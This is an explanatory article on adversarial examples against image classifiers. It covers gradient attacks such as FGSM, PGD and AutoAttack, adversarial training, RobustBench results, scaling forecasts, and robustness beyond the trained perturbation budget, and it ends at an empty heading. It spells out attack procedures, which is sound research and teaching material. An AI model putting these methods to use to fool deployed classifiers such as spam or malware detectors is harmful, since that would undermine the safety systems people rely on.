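# Adversarial examples in high-dimensional input spaces: why small perturbations remain easy to find after adversarial training

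## What is an adversarial example, and what does adversarial training do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of the research concerns neural networks that label photographs, though spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness. People usually see no difference between the original photograph and the altered one. Adversarial training, the most successful remedy so far, trains the network on adversarial examples. Attacks then fail more often, but even the best networks still misclassify a good share of images under attack, and researchers disagree about why. In one family of explanations, the cause is the large number of values that make up an image.

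### Images as points, and the size of a change

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Put in one list, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. The number of dimensions is called the input dimension, d. A 32×32 picture has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and a 224×224 picture has d = 150,528. The field's usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each class, and the surface where its answer changes is the decision boundary.

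Altering a picture x means moving its point by some perturbation δ, to x′ = x + δ. Two measures of the size of δ dominate the literature:

- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is the ordinary straight-line length of the move;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single number.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the perturbation, measured in a stated norm. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On most pictures this causes at most a faint mottling.

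The ℓ∞ limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once. A limit of 8 levels per value (8/255) therefore allows an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7, on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 12 on a 224×224 picture. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 allows a change of little more than 2 levels per value if spread evenly, or a change of half the range to a single value.

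### The discovery

Researchers had been attacking linear spam filters since 2004, according to the history in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). In 2013 two groups took the idea much further. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives how fast the score changes as each input number changes. They followed the gradient to alter a handwritten "3" until a classifier read it as a "7", although the image only weakly resembled a 7. They also got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time by adding as few as five to ten keywords.

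Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r (in the ℓ2 norm) such that the network assigns l to x + r and every value stays in its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the label l, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. This worked on every image and every network they tried. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, an object-recognition network, labels a series of altered pictures "ostrich" after an average change of under 2 levels in 255. A fairly large fraction of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on different pictures, so the errors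 are unlikely to be quirks of one training run.

### Three meanings of "wrong"

"Gets it wrong" turns out to be ambiguous. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, pulled apart three definitions that the literature had used. Write h(x) for the classifier's answer and c(x) for the true label. An altered input x′ might count as adversarial because of:

- a changed prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x);
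- entry into the error set, the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong: h(x′) ≠ c(x′);
- loss of the original label: h(x′) ≠ c(x).

All three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original input correctly, h(x) = c(x), and the small change did not alter the true label, c(x′) = c(x). Without the second condition, they can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues study rules over strings of random bits, and an example of that kind, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows the difference. Suppose a string is truly positive when ten particular bits are all 1, but the learned rule also requires ninety irrelevant bits to be 1. An attacker has to flip about 50 bits of a typical string to change the learned rule's prediction, but only about five to produce an error, because setting the ten relevant bits to 1 makes the string truly positive while the learned rule still labels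 it negative. This classifier is therefore robust by the first definition but fragile by the second.

The distinction matters less for images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the three definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. That is mostly fair, but a small perturbation can sometimes change which label is correct. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a strong attack against their best CIFAR-10 network at the 8/255 budget. From a small test with human viewers, they estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the resulting images. The choice of definition also determines what a theorem can prove. A perfect classifier has an empty error set,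 so it has no adversarial examples under the second definition, but it can have many under the other two wherever two true classes lie close together.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x with label y. An attacker who knows the network can use the same method to raise the loss by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image.

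The cheapest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who had come to think that networks behave almost linearly, proposed

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives a slope for each colour value. The attacker raises a colour value by ε if its slope is positive and lowers it by ε if its slope is negative, regardless of how steep the slope is. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the attack takes very little computation. On handwritten digits, with the large budget of 0.25, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

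A real loss surface curves, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for the projection, which returns the image to the permitted budget. In the ℓ∞ norm the projection is simple clipping. Take a colour value that starts at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. If it has climbed to 107 and the next step would carry it to 109, the projection sets it back to 108. For an ℓ2 budget the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation until its length is ε. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times, keeping the best result. (The word "descent" is a relic of the convention of minimising; the attack climbs.)

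### Training on the worst case found

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the first practical method for adversarial training. They weighted the losses on clean and gradient-sign images equally, and recomputed the gradient-sign images as the network changed. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Much of that kind of protection is illusory. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with large budgets a network can adapt to the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and still have no resistance to PGD. They started instead from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

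min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds, for each image, the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. The E averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels. The outer minimisation searches for the weights that make that average as small as possible. If the average were near zero, perturbations within the budget would fool the network on at most a few images.

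One training iteration on CIFAR-10 then goes as follows in Mądry and colleagues' version:

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add to each a random perturbation within the budget of 8 levels.
3. Run PGD against the current weights, seven steps of 2 levels each, clipping after every step.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, keep the original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
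5. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, throw the altered images away, and draw the next batch.

Step 4 computes the gradient as if the worst perturbation were fixed, although it shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers by showing that the gradient at the worst point also gives a downhill direction for the worst-case loss. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, so Mądry and colleagues rely on their experiment, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

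Current practice differs mainly in the details. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten PGD steps, so each iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also use the TRADES loss, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). TRADES takes the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the gap between the network's output on that image and its output at the worst nearby point. The weight on this penalty controls how much clean accuracy is given up for robustness.

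### Why a measured robustness is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly for every perturbation within the budget. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out, computing the second number exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and count the survivors. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, whereas a failed one proves only that this attack failed, and a better one might have succeeded. The measured figure can therefore only be too high. (Certification methods approach from the other side and prove a lower bound, often a very loose one.)

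Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, to 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

The gap can be far worse than that, because a defence can spoil the attacker's gradient without moving the decision boundary away from the data. Biggio and colleagues ran into this in 2013, when neural networks looked much more secure than other classifiers in their tests because the score was so flat in places that the attack stopped almost at once. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient. Some put a step with no usable derivative in front of the network, such as a filter that cleans up the image. Others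 randomised the input, so that a single gradient was mostly noise, or ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

An attacker can get around each of these tricks. The cleaning filter returns nearly the same image it receives, so the attacker can run it as normal going forwards and pretend it does nothing when computing gradients. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For long chains of computation, the attacker uses a change of variables. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training, also among the nine defences they examined, did not depend on hidden gradients, and their attacks did not disprove its claims.

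They also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the network's internals beats one with access;
- random sampling finds errors that gradients miss;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker;
- an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified.

Some defences hide gradients without showing all of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) therefore reject other researchers' practice of treating the absence of the signs as proof that a defence does not hide gradients.

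### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Gradients can also disappear by accident. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks as the network's confidence in the right class approaches 100%, and at some point the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, though it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, now the standard test, to catch failures of this sort without any tuning by hand. It combines four attacks:

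- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts large and halves whenever progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far. A badly chosen step size had been a common reason for PGD to fail.
- The same procedure on a different loss, the gap between the right class's score and a rival's, divided by another difference of scores. Rescaling the scores cancels out of this ratio. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
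- FAB, which seeks the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so a missing gradient does not affect it.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because a defence can resist one and fail against another. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Another had 79.28% accuracy under FAB, the same as with no attack, but only 20.44% under Square Attack. Across 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, and in 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Adversarially trained networks held up much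 better. The one from Mądry and colleagues' paper lost three points, ending at 44.04%.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and others started in 2020, tests every entry with AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, on the grounds that no standard test handles them reliably. Because defences could eventually become fitted to AutoAttack, RobustBench also invites attacks tailored to particular networks and shows the lowest accuracy found. These extra attacks can make very little difference for networks that meet the entry conditions. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack.

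## How often do strong attacks still succeed after adversarial training?

On CIFAR-10, at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255, an attacker can still turn 21.7% of correct answers into errors on the network with the highest published robust accuracy. That network, from the 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues, classifies 95.76% of test images correctly when they are clean and 74.97% under AutoAttack. An undefended network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and none under attack.

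### The record since 2017

Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues reached 53.08% in 2019 with the TRADES loss. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88% with a much larger network and extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Wang, Pang and colleagues passed 70% in 2023 using 50 million synthetic images (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*), and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 using 300 million.

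| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct images lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 37.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 27.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
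| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |

The last column did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The robust accuracy of Wu and colleagues' network is 1.3 points higher than its predecessor's, but its clean accuracy is 2.1 points higher, so attacks succeed on a slightly larger share of the images it classifies correctly when clean.

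MeanSparse is an add-on that flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features. Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 73.71% on its own and 75.28% with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, but RobustBench also lists an attack tailored to the add-on, which lowers the accuracy to 73.10%. Another network scored 71.07% on its own, 72.08% with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, and 68.94% under the tailored attack. So the add-on probably made these networks a little less robust.

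No 2026 result appears to have passed 74.97%. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, reached 72.03% with a smaller network, 0.7 points more than Wu and colleagues got at that size. Their method also trains the classifier to compute internal features similar to those of an image generator. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench, which does not include Wu and colleagues' network.

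### What produced the gains

Extra data made the largest difference. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, first on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone and then with outside photographs added. On the leaderboard, the version without the added photographs scores 57.20% and the version with them scores 65.88%. WideResNet-70-16 is a convolutional network 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width. Most record holders before 2025 belong to the WideResNet family.

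Later groups got gains of this kind without any outside photographs. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step, on the same 50,000 images and used it to generate millions more. Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model than earlier groups had. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but the newer model has a better Fréchet inception distance (FID), 1.97 against 3.17. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and zero is a perfect match. In a comparison using a million images from each model, a WideResNet-28-10 and nearly the same training procedure, the newer model's images raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96%.

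Other runs by Wang and colleagues show roughly how much a larger network and longer training help. With a million synthetic images and 400 epochs of training, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to the larger WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 65.54%. Increasing to 50 million images and 2,000 epochs then raised the larger network's robust accuracy to 70.69%. Longer training benefits from more images because an epoch here means 50,000 images, however many are available, so a long run on a small collection repeats the same images many times. This repetition leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while the training loss keeps improving. Wang and colleagues found that the newer synthetic images eliminated robust overfitting.

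Wu and colleagues used the same synthetic images with a different architecture, a vision transformer, which divides each picture into patches (here 2×2 pixels) and learns which patches to combine. Researchers had thought vision transformers unsuitable for small data sets because they overfit easily, and without synthetic images they do. Under 40 steps of PGD, the transformer's accuracy was 56.85% when trained only on the original pictures, 73.77% when trained on a mix of 90% synthetic and 10% original pictures, and 73.56% when trained on synthetic pictures alone. Accuracy on unperturbed pictures also rose, from 77% to 94%.

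After that, the gains came from size and time. With 50 million synthetic images throughout, Wu and colleagues got these AutoAttack results:

- 71.31% for the smaller transformer after 2,000 epochs;
- 72.17% for a larger transformer after 2,000 epochs;
- 72.52% for the smaller one after 6,000 epochs;
- 74.97% for the larger one after 10,000 epochs.

At the training speed Wu and colleagues report, the last run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The architecture seems to have helped too. The smaller transformer has a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16 and needs 22 billion operations per image instead of 39 billion, yet it is slightly more robust (71.31% against 70.69%). They also changed the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. The transformer trained badly without this change, but the same change improved a WideResNet by only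 0.1 points, so the optimiser doesn't explain the transformer's lead by itself.

### How far more scale could go

To predict what further scaling would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They used seven sources of synthetic data that varied widely in quality, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million images, and with rare exceptions a network saw each image only once.

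They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, it can be written as

L = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^v / D^β + E(1 + F)^u.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data set grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality. Worse images (a higher F) raise the second and third terms. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants (A, B, E and the exponents) to 40 runs on their best images, and fitted the two quality exponents, u and v, to runs on images from three other sources.

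The formula then accurately predicted the loss on another source held out from the fitting. It worked poorly on the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, but a more complicated formula that could handle them led to similar conclusions.

The fit also implies that, to minimise the loss for a given amount of computation, the network and the data set should grow at nearly the same rate. Training in these experiments takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D under the usual rule for language models. By this standard, Wang and colleagues used too large a network and too few images. Their network had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%, while one with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train a WideResNet-94-16 and got their 73.71%.

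In the long-run forecast, the loss settles at E, estimated from the fit as 0.48, even with perfect synthetic images (F = 0) and no limit on N or D. Bartoldson and colleagues convert this to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching the level they estimate for people, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which they equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. That is nearly a billion times as many operations as their record network took, which was a little over 10²¹.

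The figure of 10³⁰ is less certain than the plateau, because it extends a curve for one family of networks and one training method across about nine orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer has already done better than a WideResNet that needs more computation per image, and Bartoldson and colleagues wanted their own study repeated with transformers. The plateau is less sensitive to such changes, but it depends on a formula that assumes a constant term. Huang and colleagues also suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help, citing evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones.

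### When the attack changes the picture

A plateau in accuracy under attack below 100% would make sense if the attack sometimes changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the clean originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

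On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images is based on this figure. GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the 2,629 correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues also judged the images one by one. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four viewers labelled it correctly, or if one viewer did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most viewers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The others showed no clear object.

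A network that saw exactly as people do would probably score nearer 90% than 100% on the benchmark, because some of the images are invalid. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the average person's to 96.46%, but most of the network's failures remain. The network classified 9,368 clean images correctly, and the attack caused it to misclassify 1,997 of them. Even if all 727 invalid images were among those, the attack would still have caused 1,270 genuine errors, about 14% of the 9,368.

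The 10% figure is rough, partly because the viewers were only three people, all from the research team. Many of the 2,629 images were also hard to classify before the attack, and the same viewers misclassified at least a tenth of the clean versions. AutoAttack targeted the network rather than the viewers, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Its close match with the predicted plateau could be partly luck. The set of invalid images would also differ from one network to the next. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the ceiling may matter more as networks improve.

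### What an attack costs

Finding the remaining errors takes little computation. For most of their measurements, Bartoldson and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with 40 steps of PGD targeting the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Measured accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with AutoAttack. If AutoAttack causes errors on 20 of 100 images, this much simpler attack causes them on about 19.

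The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack varies. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the smaller transformer kept 73.52% accuracy under 40 PGD steps after 1,000 epochs of training, and 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. This suggests a gap of about two points, though the figures come from different networks.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A forward pass through WideResNet-70-16 takes about 39 billion operations, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as many. A 40-step attack therefore needs around 5 trillion operations, or about a hundredth of a second on one H100 at full speed. With the computation used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, an attacker could run about 200 million such attacks.

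The more elaborate parts of AutoAttack may add nothing when a network's gradients are sound. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that small networks trained with a faster form of adversarial training kept 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. FAB and Square Attack found no errors beyond those found by the two PGD-style attacks.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the step at which each image was misclassified under attack. The test used a small network, 28×28 greyscale images of clothing and 20 PGD steps, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended network misclassified all 10,000 images, most of them at the first step. After adversarial training at the same budget, the network still classified 73% correctly after all 20 steps. Some of the other images were misclassified early, while others took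 many steps. The attack still caused errors on more than a tenth of the images that the adversarially trained network had originally classified correctly.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, with 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. Wu and colleagues' best network classifies 82.45% of clean images correctly and 44.07% under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, so the attack overturns 47% of its correct answers. The leading entry on RobustBench, Wang and colleagues' network, gets 75.22% and 42.67%. MeanSparse again looked better at first, with 44.78%, but dropped to 42.25% under a tailored attack.

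ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224×224 pixels. The standard perturbation budget is 4/255. At that budget, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the record for accuracy under attack from 59.6% to 71.0%, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The attack therefore makes their network misclassify about 15% of the images it otherwise gets right.

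Their network is a transformer with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Ordinary adversarial training at that scale would have required too much computation, so they did most of the training on images shrunk to 84×84, with only two PGD steps per image, and finished with much shorter runs on larger images with three steps. The full training took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record.

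Here too, a larger network helped little without more data. With ImageNet alone, replacing a large transformer with a huge one raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 0.2 points. Training the large transformer on a data set about ten times the size, with the same length of training, raised it by 1.4 points. Robustness was still improving at the largest scale tested.

Comparing ImageNet with CIFAR can't isolate the effect of image size on robustness. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR input, but each value can be changed by only half as much, and the training data are far richer. ImageNet's better results therefore don't show that larger images are easier to defend.

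### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images than ordinarily trained networks do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this difference for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best ordinary network for the data set and then against ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

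| Benchmark | Networks | Against the best | Against similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the better guide to how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs. But about half of the matches are approximate, because nobody has published a result for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

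The averages also overstate how much clean accuracy robust networks now give up, because they include every early attempt on the leaderboard. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail the best ordinary network by 5.85 points, compared with 12 in the averages. One robust and one ordinary network on the leaderboard share an architecture, WideResNet-28-10. Wang and colleagues' robust version classifies 92.44% of clean images correctly and the ordinary version 94.78%, a gap of 2.3 points. Bunzel uses a better ordinary result for that architecture, 96.0%, which widens the gap to 3.6. Even that may be too small, because the robust network trained on millions of synthetic images, which might also have improved an ordinary network.

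Some chart captions in VanillaBench wrongly give the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks as 27% to 64%. The leaderboard runs from 0% to 73.71%, even without MeanSparse. Bunzel's own text cites 75.28% for MeanSparse, not the corrected 73.10%. The clean-accuracy tables, which matter more here, are consistent with the leaderboard. Their largest gap is 54.77 points below the best ordinary network's 99.50%, and the leaderboard includes a network with the corresponding clean accuracy of 44.73%.

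The loss in clean accuracy depends partly on the weight of the TRADES penalty. Wu and colleagues tried weights from 2 to 6 on their smaller transformer. As the weight increased, clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a weight of 3 and fell to 70.69% at 6, so weights above 3 reduced clean accuracy without making the network more robust.

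## What about changes the network was not trained against?

Adversarial training protects a chosen region around each training image. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, this region contains every image whose colour values are all within 8 levels of the original's. An attacker can leave the region by making larger changes of the same kind, or changes that are small by some other measure. Robust accuracy falls in both cases, sometimes to zero.

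### Larger changes of the same kind

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network at all of them. These are their AutoAttack results for WideResNet-28-10:

| Trained at | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.37% | 25.18% | 2.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
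| 1/255 | 94.67% | 85.66% | 73.62% | 44.23% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 85.56% | 77.53% | 57.17% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 84.95% | 79.14% | 63.09% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 80.94% | 75.03% | 60.88% | 37.51% |

The network trained at 4/255 classifies half as many images correctly at 8/255 as at 4/255, and the one trained at 1/255 gets almost none right at 8/255. Training at 8/255 helps against the largest changes but lowers accuracy on clean images and under smaller attacks. All these networks are weaker than the leaderboard's best, so how their accuracy declines matters more than the accuracy levels themselves.

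That decline barely steepens beyond the trained budget. For a smaller network trained at 4/255, Hou and Liu measured accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at finer intervals. It was 78.61% at 2/255 and 65.51% at 4/255, then 58.19%, 50.60%, 43.32% and 36.57% at 5/255, 6/255, 7/255 and 8/255. For each additional 1/255, accuracy fell by about 6.5 points just inside the trained budget and about 7 just outside it.

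Their proposed remedy is a single network that takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. They report that it matches or beats the best specialist at every budget, but the apparent gain at larger budgets came from using a weaker attack, PGD. Under PGD at 8/255, the network scores 46.63% against the specialist's 45.09%. Under AutoAttack, it drops to 24.47%, well below the specialist's 37.51%, and it beats the specialists only at 1/255.

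On MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the decline can be abrupt. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and saw its accuracy drop sharply just beyond that budget. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the network kept 88% accuracy at 0.3, but that a change of 0.34 was enough to fool it on half the images.

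In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found a likely reason why a network trained on MNIST fails against changes slightly larger than those it was trained on. The filters in its first layer subtract roughly the training limit of 0.3 from each pixel and output zero if the result is negative. Most MNIST pixels are black, so brightening them by at most 0.3 leaves the output at zero, but a slightly larger change does not. This thresholding would not work on CIFAR-10 because photographs have few pure black or white pixels.

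Training with a larger perturbation budget does not always make a network robust to larger perturbations. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at larger budgets. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on clean images, which is what a network would score by always answering "1". At 0.5 or more, some such failure is unavoidable because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The failure at 0.4 came from the training method, since black pixels stay at or below 0.4 and white ones at or above 0.6, so a classifier can still tell them apart. One of Schott and colleagues' own classifiers, which rounds each pixel to black or white, withstood all their attacks at 0.4 on more than half the images.

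### The cube and the ball

An ℓ∞ budget limits perturbed images to a cube centred on the original image, and an ℓ2 budget limits them to a ball. In three dimensions, a cube's corners are 1.7 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces. In d dimensions the ratio is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the middles of the faces are 0.031 from the centre and the corners are 1.74 away.

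The usual ℓ2 ball, with a radius of 0.5, therefore sticks out through the faces but falls far short of the corners. Which side of a face a change lands on depends on how many values it alters. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over k values, each moves by 0.5/√k, and this exceeds 8/255 when

k < (0.5 ÷ 8/255)² ≈ 254.

The change stays well inside the cube if it is spread over all 3,072 values. If it is spread over 100 values, each moves by nearly 13 levels, which puts the change outside the cube. If it is concentrated on one value, that value moves by 16 times the permitted amount. Training within the cube includes none of the changes outside it.

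The mismatch is larger for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the individual changes. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ1 budget of 2,000 levels in total and an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels per value. If an attacker spreads the whole ℓ1 budget evenly over fewer than 500 values, each value changes by more than 4 levels and the image falls outside the cube. For example, the attacker could change eight values by 250 levels each.

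Even inside the cube, protection depends on which perturbations the training attack produces. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares two one-step attacks on small MNIST networks. The gradient-sign attack always lands on a corner of the cube. The scaled-gradient attack scales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches the budget, which leaves most pixels nearly unchanged. At the same nominal budget, the gradient-sign attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 points, and the scaled-gradient attack lowered it by only 5.5. At the largest budget tested, the gradient-sign attack lowered accuracy by 85.6 points on an undefended network, 72.1 points on a network trained against the scaled-gradient attack, and 32.6 points on a network trained against the gradient-sign attack itself.

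### Attacks in another norm

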